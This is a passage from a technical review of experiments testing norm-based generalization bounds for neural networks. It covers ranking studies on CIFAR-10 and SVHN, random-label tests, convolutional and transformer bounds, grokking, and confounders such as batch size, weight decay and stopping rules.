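The shared stopping rule limits how much this growth can differ between networks, because in a ten-class problem an example with a cross-entropy of 0.01 has a margin between about 4.6 and 6.8, whatever the optimizer. Equal inflation across all networks would not change their order, so inflation could reverse the ranking only if it were stronger in the networks with smaller generalization gaps.

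The experimenters estimated the training loss from 100 random batches, so the networks stopped at slightly different losses. These differences had a τ of 0.149 with the gap, with lower losses going with smaller gaps. The explanation of Galanti and colleagues could therefore be partly right, since a network that trained slightly too long would tend to have both larger norms and a smaller gap. But this association is much weaker than the one their explanation would have to account for.

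Dividing by the margin is a stronger check because it cancels any uniform inflation of the scores. The result for the product of spectral norms was −0.559 without the margin and −0.570 with it, so uniform inflation cannot be the main cause. Norms might still grow in ways that leave the scores unchanged.

Jiang and colleagues also evaluated networks stopped earlier, at a cross-entropy of 0.1, when many had probably not yet fitted every training image. The τ of the spectral bound was −0.386 at the early stop and −0.537 at the later one. For the version that measures distances from the initial weights, τ fell from −0.433 to −0.576. Late training thus seems to worsen the reversal but not create it. Running the same grid with squared loss would test the defence more directly.

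### The worst case instead of the average

Dziugaite and colleagues trained 10,000 networks of a similar design and judged every measure by its worst comparison. They varied the width (200 to 400 channels), the depth (two to six blocks), the learning rate (0.001 to 0.01), the dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN) and the training set size N (6,250, 12,500, 25,000 or 50,000). They trained every network using SGD with momentum, without dropout or weight decay, and tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks.

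Each of the 24 measures had at least one comparison in which it was wrong for every pair of seeds that passed the noise filter. The breakdown by setting is more informative than this worst case.

Norm-based measures did better than the others when only the learning rate changed. This probably isn't true of all norms, because spectral measures did poorly on average in both studies, and in the earlier one the spectral product ranked learning rates backwards. Even so, the finding makes it hard to conclude that norm-based measures fail in general.

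Changes in depth were much harder to rank. Many measures failed in most of the depth comparisons, and on CIFAR-10 no measure's average was much better than chance. Jiang and colleagues had found a depth score of 0.93 for the path norm on the same dataset, but the two grids covered different ranges and most of the earlier networks used dropout. Dziugaite and colleagues note that their smaller networks overfitted CIFAR-10 considerably. On SVHN alone, by contrast, the path norm ranked every depth comparison correctly.

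A PAC-Bayesian measure that combines the length of the weight vector with the network's tolerance to noise had ten notable failures when depth varied among the SVHN networks. All ten involved very wide networks trained with a low learning rate on only 6,250 examples.

Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether a single linear formula could predict the size of the gap from a measure, and many measures did pass this test. The path norm and PAC-Bayesian measures of noise tolerance were among the best. The path norm therefore provides some information about the gap across settings, even though its ranking can fail completely in some of them.

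### Why most measures ranked N correctly

Most of the 24 measures correctly predicted that the gap shrinks as N grows, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter found that the bounds rose with N on MNIST. Much of this apparent disagreement arises because the studies required different things of a bound.

Dziugaite and colleagues divided every measure by √N, where N is the number of training examples, and scored only whether the measure changed in the same direction as the generalization gap. When only N varies, a count of the weights passes this test automatically, because dividing by √N makes it fall as N grows. A norm product also passes if it grows more slowly than √N. Between 6,250 and 50,000 examples, √N increases by a factor of 2.83, so the product could rise 2.5-fold and still get a perfect score. A good score when N varies is therefore weak evidence that norms predict the gap.

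Nagarajan and Kolter's bounds contained the same 1/√N, so this factor alone cannot account for the different results. What differed was how fast the norms grew, and batch size had a large effect on that. Their exponents imply the following changes when N grows eightfold:

| Batch size | Bound multiplied by | Test error multiplied by | Direction of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.41 | wrong |
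| 32 | 0.62 | 0.40 | right |

With batches of 32, the bound passes the ranking test even though it falls much too slowly. Dziugaite and colleagues do not state their batch size in the paper, but a batch size of 1 would be unusual for training 10,000 convolutional networks. If they used ordinary batches, the two studies agree on the direction of the bound's change, and only the MNIST experiments tested its rate.

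The stopping rules may also have contributed. Nagarajan and Kolter trained until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, which in a ten-class problem implies a cross-entropy of at most 0.0004 on each of those examples. Dziugaite and colleagues stopped at an average cross-entropy of 0.01, about 25 times higher, which leaves less time for the norms to grow after the network has fitted its data. Nobody has tested this effect by changing only the stopping rule, and the first study used fully connected networks while the second used convolutional ones.

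The optimizer may also matter. Zhang and Louis used the same definitions, but the curves that changed direction in their experiments came from networks trained with Adam, whereas the 2020 experiment used only SGD with momentum.

The worst-case analysis found some bounds that rose with N. They occurred mostly in shallow, narrow networks and involved products of Frobenius norms, and Dziugaite and colleagues connect them with the MNIST result. For the product to grow faster than √N over the full range of N, each norm needs to grow by only 19% in a network with six layers, or 6% in one with eighteen. Since the bounds rose mainly in the shallow networks, the norms of individual layers must have grown more there. Small networks may have to increase their weights more to fit additional examples.

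### Width

Neither large study is a strong test of width, because width barely affected the gap in either. In the 2019 experiment, the rule "the wider network has the smaller gap" scored only 0.171, meaning it was right in about 59% of comparisons. In the 2020 experiment, noise made most width comparisons unusable.

Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, studied the effect of width alone by training networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST and increasing the number of hidden units. On CIFAR-10, test error kept falling even after the networks were large enough to fit all their training data, and ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, behaved the same way. The existing norm-based bounds rose with width.

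The initial weights explain much of this rise. If every hidden unit starts with a random weight vector of about the same length, the Frobenius norm of the layer grows like √h before training begins, so a network with 64 times as many units starts with eight times the norm. Neyshabur and colleagues also found that training moved the layer a shorter distance from its initialization as h grew. The trained weight vectors were almost perpendicular to their starting points in small networks but almost parallel to them in large ones, so the norm of a wide layer mostly reflects its initialization.

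They built a new bound on these observations. For hidden unit i, let βᵢ be the distance that its incoming weights moved during training and αᵢ the length of its outgoing weights. Apart from constants and the length of the inputs, the main term of the bound is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\alpha_i\beta_i$$

In their experiments, both αᵢ and βᵢ shrank faster than 1/√h. Each product αᵢβᵢ therefore shrank faster than 1/h, so the sum of h such products fell as the network got wider. The full bound also has a term for the initial weights and one of order √(h/N), which they found to be small in the range they tested. Their measure fell as width increased, as did the test error.

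This shows that a norm-based bound can have the right dependence on width. It is less convincing as a prediction, because Neyshabur and colleagues designed the bound around quantities they had already measured shrinking with width. The same bound's norm term stayed nearly flat in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiment with one hidden layer, so the bound did not also have the right dependence on N.

Distance from initialization does not seem to shrink with width in every architecture either. In the convolutional networks of Jiang and colleagues, it scored −0.166 on width, close to the −0.171 for the number of weights. In the networks stopped at a cross-entropy of 0.1, the two scores were identical to four decimal places. The distance therefore probably grew with width in most of these networks. The two studies differ in depth, convolution and batch normalization, and any of these could explain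 the different results.

### Transformers

The bounds from the earlier proofs do not automatically apply to transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers have attention layers, which let every position in a sequence use information from the others, and the layered ReLU network in those proofs has no such layers.

Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) ran the closest equivalent to the convolutional studies in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*. They trained 360 transformers on WMT14, a machine-translation dataset, varying the amount of data, model size and optimization settings. Their 28 metrics included the path norm and the products of spectral and Frobenius norms divided by the margin. As a group, the metrics motivated by margins and PAC-Bayesian bounds predicted the gap well, but none of them predicted the test error satisfactorily.

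These two results are compatible because language models often fit their training data only partly. Suppose one model has a training error of 30% and a gap of 2 points, and another has a training error of 10% and a gap of 8 points. A measure that ranks the gaps correctly rates the first model as better, even though its test error is 32% and the second model's is 18%. Yang and colleagues found that ranking models by gap often reversed their order by test error. The two rankings are nearly the same for image networks trained until they fit all their data.

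Margin-based measures did better at predicting the gap itself here than on CIFAR-10. But the 360 models presumably had different training errors, so a metric that only tracks how closely each model fits its data could predict the gap. The stopping rule of Jiang and colleagues was meant to exclude this possibility. Such a rule is hard to apply to translation models because fitting a large text collection completely is usually infeasible.

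Norm-based bounds for transformers also exist but have been tested much less. Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved bounds that do not grow with input length. They checked this on a single attention layer with 300 training examples. The inputs were sequences of zeros and ones, and the label was the majority value at nine fixed positions. For lengths from 20 to 200, neither the largest generalization gap in five runs nor the largest sum of absolute weights showed a trend.

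That agrees with the theorem, but the experiment can't test whether the bound ranks networks correctly, because the gap and the norm both stayed level. The experiment also didn't vary N or the architecture. For transformers with several layers, the complexity term in Trauger and Tewari's bound contains norms raised to a power that grows with the number of layers, so using the bound to compare transformers of different depths would probably run into the same problem as with the convolutional networks.

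## Which experiments support the norm-based bounds?

An earlier experiment supported the spectral bound that ranked most of Jiang and colleagues' networks backwards. In 2017, Bartlett and colleagues kept the network and training settings fixed, changed only the data, and found that their measure was higher when the data were harder to learn. Other groups have since found norms that rise and fall with the generalization gap, though mostly under special training conditions.

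### Harder data, smaller margins

Bartlett and colleagues trained an AlexNet on CIFAR-10 using plain SGD with a step size of 0.01, without weight decay, batch normalization or any other regularization. The gap between training and test error was about 0.3 with the true labels and 0.9 with random ones. The product of spectral norms was also larger for random labels, and it rose with the gap in both runs. The length of the whole weight vector did not track the gap.

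Once the network had fitted its training data, the generalization gap levelled off but the spectral product kept growing. The product divided by the margin declined over the same period.

The rise within each run is weak evidence because an untrained network has almost no gap, so anything that grows during training will correlate with the gap until the network has fitted its data. The comparison between true and random labels is more informative because the architecture, number of examples and step size were the same for both.

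For a finer comparison, Bartlett and colleagues looked at the normalized margins of all the training examples:

$$\frac{\text{margin}}{C\,B/\sqrt N}$$

Here C is the spectral product times the correction factor from their bound, and B is the root-mean-square length of the inputs. Larger normalized margins mean a smaller bound. The raw margins for true and random labels looked similar, but the normalized margins were clearly smaller for random labels.

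| Comparison | Normalized margins |
|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, true labels | far larger for MNIST |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, random labels | nearly equal, slightly smaller for MNIST |
| CIFAR-100 with true labels and CIFAR-10 with random labels | nearly equal |
| CIFAR-10 with random images and with random labels | smaller for random images |

CIFAR-100 contains photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10, but divided into 100 classes instead of ten. The random images were Gaussian noise with the same means and correlations as the real ones.

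Most of these results fit the measured errors. MNIST is easy to classify with its true labels, and with random labels no network can beat chance on test data from either MNIST or CIFAR-10. The last row fits less well. The images carry no information about the labels when either is random, so the gap should be about 0.9 in both cases, but the normalized margins differed.

The experiment tests the order of the bounds but not their size. Bartlett and colleagues rescaled the norm-product curves so that the ones for random labels met, and they left the bound's logarithmic factors out of their plots. They also tried weight decay, at strengths up to 10⁻⁴, and saw no change in the normalized margins.

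### Equal training loss, different test loss

Changing the data changes many things at once. In *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018) kept the final training data and the architecture fixed and compared networks with the same training loss.

To make such networks differ, they pretrained a five-layer convolutional network for 30 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10 with some of the labels shuffled. They then trained it for 80 epochs on the true labels and picked the snapshot whose training cross-entropy was closest to 0.006. Every network had zero training error, but test error and test loss rose with the number of labels shuffled during pretraining. Starting from larger random weights also raised both.

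In a related experiment with a three-layer network, each run stopped at a training cross-entropy of 0.0044 ± 0.0001. Across these runs, test error rose with the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. This is good evidence that the norms predict generalization, because the number of examples, the architecture and the training loss were held constant. The shuffled labels could still have raised the norms and worsened test error through separate mechanisms.

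The paper's main result comes from dividing each layer's weights by their norm after training. For a ReLU network this divides every score by the norm product ρ:

$$f(W;x)=\rho\, f(\tilde W;x),\qquad \|\tilde W_l\|=1 \text{ for every layer } l$$

Normalization changes a network's cross-entropy but not its predicted labels. Increasing ρ alone can lower the training cross-entropy, so two unnormalized networks can have equally small training losses for different reasons. After normalization, all the networks belong to one class with a norm product of 1, and the bound on the gap is the same for all of them. If that bound is small, the points on a plot of test loss against training loss must lie close to a line of slope 1.

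Liao and colleagues did find nearly straight lines. R² is the share of the variation in test loss that the line accounts for.

| Networks | Slope | Intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pretrained on shuffled labels | 0.836 | 0.377 | 0.9998 |
| CIFAR-10, same method but normalized by the sum of absolute weights | 0.836 | 0.378 | 0.9998 |
| CIFAR-10, default initialization only | 0.812 | 0.433 | 0.966 |
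| CIFAR-10, true labels and fully random labels | 0.964 | 0.084 | 0.9999 |
| MNIST, initial weights of different sizes | 1.008 | −0.017 | 1.0000 |

They concluded that the classical bounds are surprisingly tight. The numbers support a weaker conclusion, because all the normalized losses lie close to ln 10, or about 2.303, the loss of a network that gives all ten classes the same probability. In one MNIST network, the average score of the most likely class was 60.6 before normalization and 0.027 afterwards, which implies a ρ of about 2,270. With scores that small, the cross-entropy is approximately

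$$\text{loss}\;\approx\;\ln 10-(\text{score of the correct class}-\text{average score of all classes})$$

The normalized loss is therefore another form of the average normalized margin, much like the quantity Bartlett and colleagues plotted. Every line in the table passes almost exactly through the point where both losses equal ln 10 (for the first row, 0.836 × 2.303 + 0.377 = 2.302). So the slope is the share of the average training margin that remains on test images, about 84% for the pretrained CIFAR-10 networks.

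This is also why the choice of norm made no difference. Dividing a network's scores by a larger number only moves its point along the line towards ln 10. Any divisor that made the scores small enough would have given much the same line, so the line's straightness is weak evidence that ρ is the right measure of complexity.

Networks trained on random labels are an exception. Their average margin falls to zero on test images, so they fall near the line only if normalization makes their training margins tiny as well. Liao and colleagues found that it did, with normalized training losses close to ln 10, so the norms do contain information about these networks. The line is weaker evidence, since any two tight clusters of points lie near a line.

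The bound is also too loose to be useful. If the 784 pixels of an MNIST image have a standard deviation of 1, the image has a length of about 28. With B = 28, ρ = 1 and N = 50,000 examples, ρB/√N is 0.125, ignoring constants. The average normalized training loss of the MNIST network was only about 0.024 below chance, so a bound of this size would allow the network to perform at chance on new images.

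### Counting each convolutional filter once

Galanti, Xu and colleagues, in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Sparse Neural Networks*, supported the bounds more directly by making them smaller for convolutional networks. Their bound uses the Frobenius norm of each layer's filter. Using the norm of the layer's full matrix instead would multiply the bound by √d when the filter appears at d positions.

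Their proof uses the fact that each unit reads only a small patch. Removing a layer leaves a sum over the k positions in the patch, which is at most k times its largest term, so the factor per layer is √k instead of √d. At the bottom of the network a single pixel remains instead of the whole image. With ρ now the product of the filters' Frobenius norms, the test error exceeds the share of training examples with margins of at most γ by no more than

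$$\frac{2\sqrt2\,(\rho+1)\,b}{\gamma\sqrt N}\Big(1+\sqrt{2\big(L\ln2+\textstyle\sum_{l<L}\ln k_l+\ln q\big)}\Big)\sqrt{\textstyle\prod_{l<L}k_l}\;+\;3\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2(\rho+2)^2/\delta\big)}{2N}}$$

where q is the number of classes, k_l the number of positions that layer l's filter covers, and b the root-mean-square length of a pixel at the position where this is largest.

The new bound can be much smaller than the fully connected one. Suppose a network has L layers whose filters each cover two positions without overlapping, and its input is an image with 2^L pixels. If brightness is spread evenly over the pixels, the new bound is smaller by a factor of 2^(L(L−1)/4), which is about six million for ten layers and 1,024 pixels. The reduction does not require the same filter at every position. If the filters differ, the bound uses the largest filter norm in each layer instead of the shared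 norm.

Nong and Ledent object that the bound still grows exponentially with depth, because the required number of examples contains a factor of k for each layer. This factor cancels in the example without overlaps, since a single pixel has only a small part of the image's squared length, but it does not cancel when filters overlap. If the filters move one pixel at a time, the bound doubles with each layer for 2 × 2 filters and triples for 3 × 3 filters.

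Galanti and colleagues blame cross-entropy for the poor results in earlier tests, so they trained networks on MNIST with squared loss. They also used weight normalization, which stores the size and direction of each layer's weights separately, and a weight decay of 0.003. For networks with three convolutional layers and 200, 600 or 1,000 channels, their bound ended up close to 1, well below four published alternatives. Increasing the width left all the bounds nearly unchanged. When they raised the weight decay from 0.0008 to 0.004, the bound and the generalization gap fell together. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' grid of trained networks, where the product of Frobenius norms did well at ranking the gaps of networks that differed in weight decay.

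Depth was again a problem, because the bound increased exponentially from four to nine layers, although more slowly than that of Golowich and colleagues. In the preprint that preceded this paper, Galanti and colleagues had reported that both ρ/√N and the gap generally fell with depth on MNIST. But ρ/√N leaves out the factor of √k that each layer adds to the full bound. Those networks used mostly 3 × 3 filters, so the norm product would have to shrink threefold with every added layer to keep the full bound from growing.

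The preprint also tested how the norms change with N. The task was to tell apart two classes of CIFAR-5m, a set of six million synthetic images resembling those in CIFAR-10. Each network trained for 5,000 epochs, and the results are averages over five runs.

| N | ρ, 5 layers | ρ/√N | Gap in error | ρ, 6 layers | ρ/√N | Gap in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.5 | 4.45 | 0.182 | 277.8 | 12.43 | 0.210 |
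| 2,000 | 71.7 | 1.60 | 0.036 | 287.3 | 6.43 | 0.062 |
| 10,000 | 68.0 | 0.68 | 0.013 | 298.4 | 2.98 | 0.014 |
| 40,000 | 64.6 | 0.32 | 0.003 | 265.3 | 1.33 | 0.003 |
| 182,394 | 65.0 | 0.15 | 0.003 | 259.4 | 0.61 | 0.002 |

The norm product hardly grew as N rose, unlike in Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST experiments, so ρ/√N fell. This is the best evidence so far that such a term can change in the same direction as the generalization gap over a wide range of N. The training method helped limit the product's growth by fixing the norm of every layer except the last and applying weight decay to that one.

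The exponents still do not match. Between 500 and 10,000 examples, the gap fell roughly as N^(−0.9) in both networks, while ρ/√N fell as N^(−0.6) in the five-layer network and N^(−0.5) in the six-layer one. Beyond 20,000 examples, the gap is too small to measure with 2,000 test images. The gap was also not proportional to ρ across the two networks. At 10,000 examples, the six-layer network had more than four times the norm product of the five-layer one but almost the same gap, though the networks also differed in weight decay, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

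Galanti and colleagues called these results "almost non-vacuous", but they were describing ρ/√N without the constants. For the five-layer network, the omitted constants multiply this value by about 500 if a pixel has length 1, so even the smallest value in the table, 0.15, corresponds to a bound of about 80. The preprint's theorem also assumes a perfect fit, whereas the five-layer network misclassified about 3% of its training images at most of the sizes tested. The later version of the theorem removes this assumption by using the margin. This version gives a bound near 1 on MNIST with the constants included, but a bound of 1 on an error is still vacuous.

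### Weight decay strong enough to prevent memorization

Berg, Conci and Aagnes, in *Rethought Generalization*, tested this bound on random labels. Their work is a short report in the style of a course project, from MIT and Harvard, and its results are less certain than those of the larger studies. They used the MNIST network with three convolutional layers and 200 channels, which has 1.6 million weights. With a margin of 1 and 99.9% confidence, they simplified the bound to

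$$\frac{116\,(\rho+1)}{\sqrt N}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2000(\rho+2)^2\big)}{2N}}$$

With all 60,000 training images, the first term is 0.47(ρ + 1) and the second is about 0.03. The bound is therefore below 1 only if the norm product ρ is less than about 1.05, and it reaches 2.9 when ρ is 5.

Berg and colleagues reproduced a bound of about 1 using Galanti and colleagues' settings, including the weight decay of 0.003. But the network could not fit random labels with that much weight decay. It memorized them perfectly only after Berg and colleagues reduced the weight decay to 0.0001, and the bound then rose well above 1. With weight decay above 0.0005, memorization failed and the bound for random labels fell as low as 0.3. The simplified formula cannot give less than 0.5 for the full data set, so they probably computed the plotted values from the actual pixel brightness. They point out that a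 low bound is of no interest when the network isn't learning its training set.

The theory predicts this trade-off, since a class of networks with a bound far below 0.9 cannot contain one that has memorized random labels. The experiment also shows why Bartlett and colleagues saw no effect of weight decay. At their strongest setting, 0.0001, this MNIST network could still memorize everything.

With a weight decay of 0.0001, the bound was much higher for fully random labels than for true ones, and in between when half the labels were random. In the half-random run, which is the most informative, the network learned the true pattern within a couple of epochs and classified about 97% of correctly labelled validation images. As it then began to memorize the random labels, validation accuracy fell and the bound rose. Most of the extra norm was in the final, fully connected layer, while the norms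 of the convolutional layers shrank in every run.

Berg and colleagues also trained on 10% to 100% of MNIST, fitted simple formulas for ρ, and extrapolated beyond the full data set. Here m is the fraction of the data set used, and constant factors are left out.

| Labels | Fitted ρ | ρ/√m | Behaviour as m grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.16m | 0.16√m | always rises |
| Half random | 1 + m/2 | 1/√m + √m/2 | falls until m = 2, then rises |
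| All random | 1 + m | 1/√m + √m | falls until m = 1, then rises |

The last column follows from the formulas. For the first row, Berg and colleagues instead expected the bound for true labels to keep falling, and suggested that more data could make it non-vacuous. But if the norm grows in proportion to N, ρ/√N grows like √N, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments.

The measured bound did fall over the range tested, so the fitted formula probably lacks a constant. Restoring the 1 from ρ + 1 gives (1 + 0.16m)/√m, which falls until m is 6.25, or 375,000 images, and then rises. Its minimum is only 31% below its value for the full data set. On these fits, more data alone would not make a clearly vacuous bound useful.

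### What separating true from random labels proves

If a bound is non-vacuous, the theorem already guarantees that it will be high for memorized random labels, so the experiment can only show whether it is lower for true labels. But when a bound is in the thousands, the theorem doesn't determine which labels give the higher value. The separation that Bartlett and colleagues found is therefore an empirical discovery about trained networks, and it answers the suggestion that networks might memorize random labels without any increase in their norms.

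The test is also coarse, because the gap on CIFAR-10 triples when the labels become random. The number of weights fails it, but many quantities that increase with how hard the labels are to fit would pass. In Berg and colleagues' experiments, the network learned the true pattern in a couple of epochs and memorized random labels in about 60, so the number of epochs would also separate the two cases. The norm does somewhat better than the number of epochs, because the bound ranked half-random and fully random labels in the right order, whereas the network reached a perfect fit slightly sooner with fully random labels.

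A measure can pass this test and still fail to rank networks trained on the same true labels, as the spectral bound did on Jiang and colleagues' grid. It can also respond too strongly to label noise, as in Belkin and colleagues' kernel experiments, where a little noise greatly increased the norm but not the test error.

Training settings can even change whether a norm rises or falls as more labels are corrupted. Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 with Adam on 10,000 FashionMNIST images, reduced to two classes, and increased the share of corrupted labels. Changing the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 reversed the trend of the path norm. More corruption increases test error, so the path norm could have had the right trend at only one of the two learning rates.

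This does not refute the earlier findings, because Bartlett and colleagues used plain SGD and a different norm. But a successful random-label test under one training recipe may not hold under another. Several PAC-Bayesian measures computed from the weights had a different problem, in that they typically hardly responded to corrupted labels.

Zhang and Louis also evaluated a bound that doesn't use the trained weights. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training labels, which they estimated with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that approximates very wide networks. This bound rose smoothly with label corruption and stayed non-vacuous. It can't reflect the effect of the optimizer or learning rate, but the result shows that a measure that doesn't use weight norms can track label difficulty.

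## Why do norms, losses and sizes change together, and how can a test separate them?

In most experiments so far, researchers changed a training setting and then measured the norms and the generalization gap. When the two changed together, the norms may have changed the gap, or the setting may have changed each separately. Most of these settings affect the norms in fairly well understood ways, and some also affect the training loss.

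### More data and smaller batches mean more updates

At a fixed number of epochs, the number of weight updates is proportional to the number of training examples divided by the batch size. With batches of 32 and 100 epochs, 1,000 examples give about 3,100 updates and 50,000 examples give about 156,000. A network trained on more data therefore has more updates in which to move away from its initial weights, whatever the extra examples contain.

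Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, found that the weights' distance from initialization in a 44-layer convolutional network grew with the logarithm of the number of updates early in training, while the learning rate was high. They compare training to a random walk through hills. The further the weights travel, the higher the hills they meet, and the time needed to cross a hill grows exponentially with its height. On flat ground, the distance would grow like the square root of the number of updates.

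In the example above, 50 times as much data would increase the distance about 1.5-fold under the logarithmic law and sevenfold if the loss surface were flat. The exponent of 0.4 that Nagarajan and Kolter measured corresponds to a factor of 4.8. If the logarithmic law also held for their networks, the extra updates alone would explain only a small part of the growth. Whether it did is uncertain, because their networks and training settings were very different.

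Smaller batches also mean more updates per epoch, and each update is noisier. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, reports that small-batch training ended 3 to 10 times farther from the initial weights than large-batch training. Small batches usually give better test accuracy too. Comparisons across batch sizes will therefore tend to show larger distances with smaller gaps, even if distance has no effect on the gap. This may be why ranking by distance put the batch sizes in the wrong order in Jiang and colleagues' grid.

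Hoffer and colleagues eliminated the loss of accuracy from large batches with three changes. They gave large-batch networks as many updates as small-batch ones, raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size to keep the noise per update constant, and computed the batch-normalization statistics on small parts of each batch. But *The Limit of the Batch Size* (2020) reports that with huge batches, or with the whole training set in one batch, longer training lowered the training loss without reaching the target test accuracy. Matching the number of updates is probably not enough to cancel the effect of batch size, so a test of the norms should keep the batch size fixed.

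### Cross-entropy keeps enlarging the weights

Training with cross-entropy keeps enlarging the weights after a network has fitted its data. With two classes, an example with a large margin m has a cross-entropy of about e^(−m), so the loss falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 when the margin grows from 4.6 to 9.2. In a five-layer network, increasing every layer's norm by 15% is enough to double the scores, and with them the margin. It also doubles the norm product ρ. Late in training, ρ therefore rises as the training loss falls, and networks that train longer have larger norms and smaller losses.

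The optimizer affects how norms change after the network has fitted the training data. In the runs by Zhang and Louis where the path norm of ResNet-50 kept rising under Adam but not under SGD, other norms behaved similarly. Under SGD with momentum, the network had fitted every training example by about epoch 27, and both the length of the weight vector and its distance from initialization then stayed almost constant. Under Adam, the network took until about epoch 114 to fit every example, and both quantities kept rising afterwards. The distance from initialization measured in the spectral norm also drifted upwards under Adam but fell slightly under SGD.

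Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam amplifies the growth of the scores, but steadily growing scores are hard to reconcile with margins that levelled off under both optimizers. ResNet-50 normally contains batch normalization, so Adam may instead have enlarged weights whose size does not affect the output.

### Width and depth set the norms before training

A common way to initialize a layer with h inputs and h outputs is to draw each weight at random with variance 2/h. The layer's Frobenius norm is then about √(2h), while its spectral norm is about 2.8 at any large width. For a stack of five such layers, quadrupling the width multiplies the product of Frobenius norms by 32 and leaves the product of spectral norms almost unchanged. Each additional layer multiplies the spectral product by about 2.8. Since wider networks often have slightly smaller gaps, larger Frobenius products will tend to accompany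 smaller gaps in a comparison across widths.

Differences in depth can reverse the trend between norm and accuracy. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, analysed about 150 image classifiers from a competition to predict generalization. For each network they averaged the logarithm of the squared spectral norm over the layers, so that adding layers doesn't by itself increase the measure. Across all the networks trained on SVHN, a larger average norm went with lower test accuracy, as the bounds suggest. But among networks of equal depth, which differed in settings such as dropout, batch size and weight decay, a larger average norm went with higher accuracy.

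Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The pooled trend, which seemed to support the norms, came from differences between depths. The evidence is limited because the trend was weak in some groups and Martin and Mahoney predicted test accuracy, not the gap. Still, it shows that a correlation across architectures can have the opposite sign from the correlation within each one.

### Weight decay

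Weight decay shrinks the weights directly and often reduces the gap as well, which may be why the product of Frobenius norms ranked weight-decay settings so well in Jiang and colleagues' grid. The smaller norm may itself reduce the gap, as the bounds suggest. Weight decay might also lead training to a different solution that has a smaller gap for other reasons, with the smaller norm only a by-product.

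Researchers can study this question through grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. N stays fixed and the training error stays near zero while the gap in error falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. According to *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026), the training loss no longer distinguishes between solutions once the network fits its data, so weight decay becomes the main influence on the weights and shrinks their norms.

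*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes a case in which the total norm does not reflect the influence of weight decay. In one task, changing the weight decay shifted the time of generalization even when the change came during a long plateau with a nearly constant norm. During the plateau, weight decay kept pulling the weights towards zero, while the updates from the loss pushed them back by about the same amount.

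*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) directly controlled the norm of a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 97 from 30% of the 9,409 possible pairs. Holding the total weight norm at a low constant value made the network generalize a median of 8.6 times sooner, and lower norms gave larger speed-ups. Howe also cites Truong and colleagues' finding that the grokking delay grows exponentially with the norm. With their constant, raising the norm by a tenth of its critical value roughly doubles the delay.

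A second experiment suggests the opposite. Howe added a training objective that made the network form similar representations of examples with the same answer. The norm rose from about 50 to between 105 and 150, but 22 of 30 runs still generalized. Howe then trained 15 networks without this objective, rescaling their weights throughout training so that their norms followed the same course as in the earlier runs. None of them generalized within 50,000 epochs.

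A smaller norm can therefore help a network generalize, but two networks with the same norm history and the same data can still have very different gaps. Howe measured the time until generalization, not how the gap scales with the norm. The experiments also used the total norm of a transformer, whereas the bounds use the norm product of a layered ReLU network.

### The maximum training loss

A tester might try to predict the gap from the largest loss on any training example, even though this is not a valid loss ceiling. This maximum tends to rise with the training set size N, even if the distribution of losses stays the same. If one example in 1,000 has a loss above 5, a training set of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing such an example, while a set of 10,000 almost certainly contains one.

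The stopping rule can matter even more. If training on N examples stops at an average cross-entropy of 0.01, a single example could have a loss of 0.01N, which is 1 for 100 examples and 500 for 50,000. Nagarajan and Kolter's margin rule exempted 1% of the training examples, or 500 out of 50,000. If it had covered every example, no example's loss could have exceeded 0.0004 at any N.

The relation to ρ can also be positive or negative. Doubling all the scores lowers the maximum loss if the network classifies every training example correctly. But in a two-class problem, if the network misclassifies an example with a margin of −2, doubling raises the loss on that example from 2.1 to 4.0. A regression coefficient for the maximum training loss could therefore mostly reflect the stopping rule. The large studies of generalization measures did not test this quantity.

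### What a regression can recover

In Nagarajan and Kolter's main experiment, ρ grew in proportion to N, so the data determined only the difference between the exponents of N and ρ, d − b = 0.43. The data are therefore equally consistent with the norms having no influence (b = 0, d = 0.43) and with their having the influence that the bound suggests (b = 1, d = 1.43). Training more networks in the same way would not distinguish these two cases, and a regression on ρ alone would give b = −0.43, as if large norms reduced the gap.

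In practice, norms scatter a little around their trend, which gives a regression something to work with. The standard error of b is roughly

$$\text{SE}(b)\approx\frac{s_{\text{gap}}}{s_\rho\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of networks, s_gap is the scatter of log(gap) around the fitted equation, and s_ρ is the scatter of log ρ among networks with the same N. Suppose there are 20 networks, the gap has 10% noise, and ρ scatters by 5%. The standard error is then 0.45, so the 95% interval for b extends about 0.9 in each direction and cannot reliably separate 0 from 1.

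If the experimenter instead sets ρ so that it typically varies by a factor of 2 at each N, the standard error falls to about 0.03. Reaching that precision with the natural scatter would take about 190 times as many networks. The natural scatter can also mislead, because whatever made one network's norm larger may also have changed its gap.

Adding the loss ceiling M to the regression can make the effects harder to separate. If the tester calculates M from the norms, M is proportional to ρ, so the data determine only the sum of the exponents on M and ρ.

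### Rescaling a trained network

The simplest way to change a norm independently is to multiply the weights by a positive constant after training. This doesn't change the predictions of a plain ReLU network, so the raw norm product cannot cause the gap in error, though the norm relative to the margins might.

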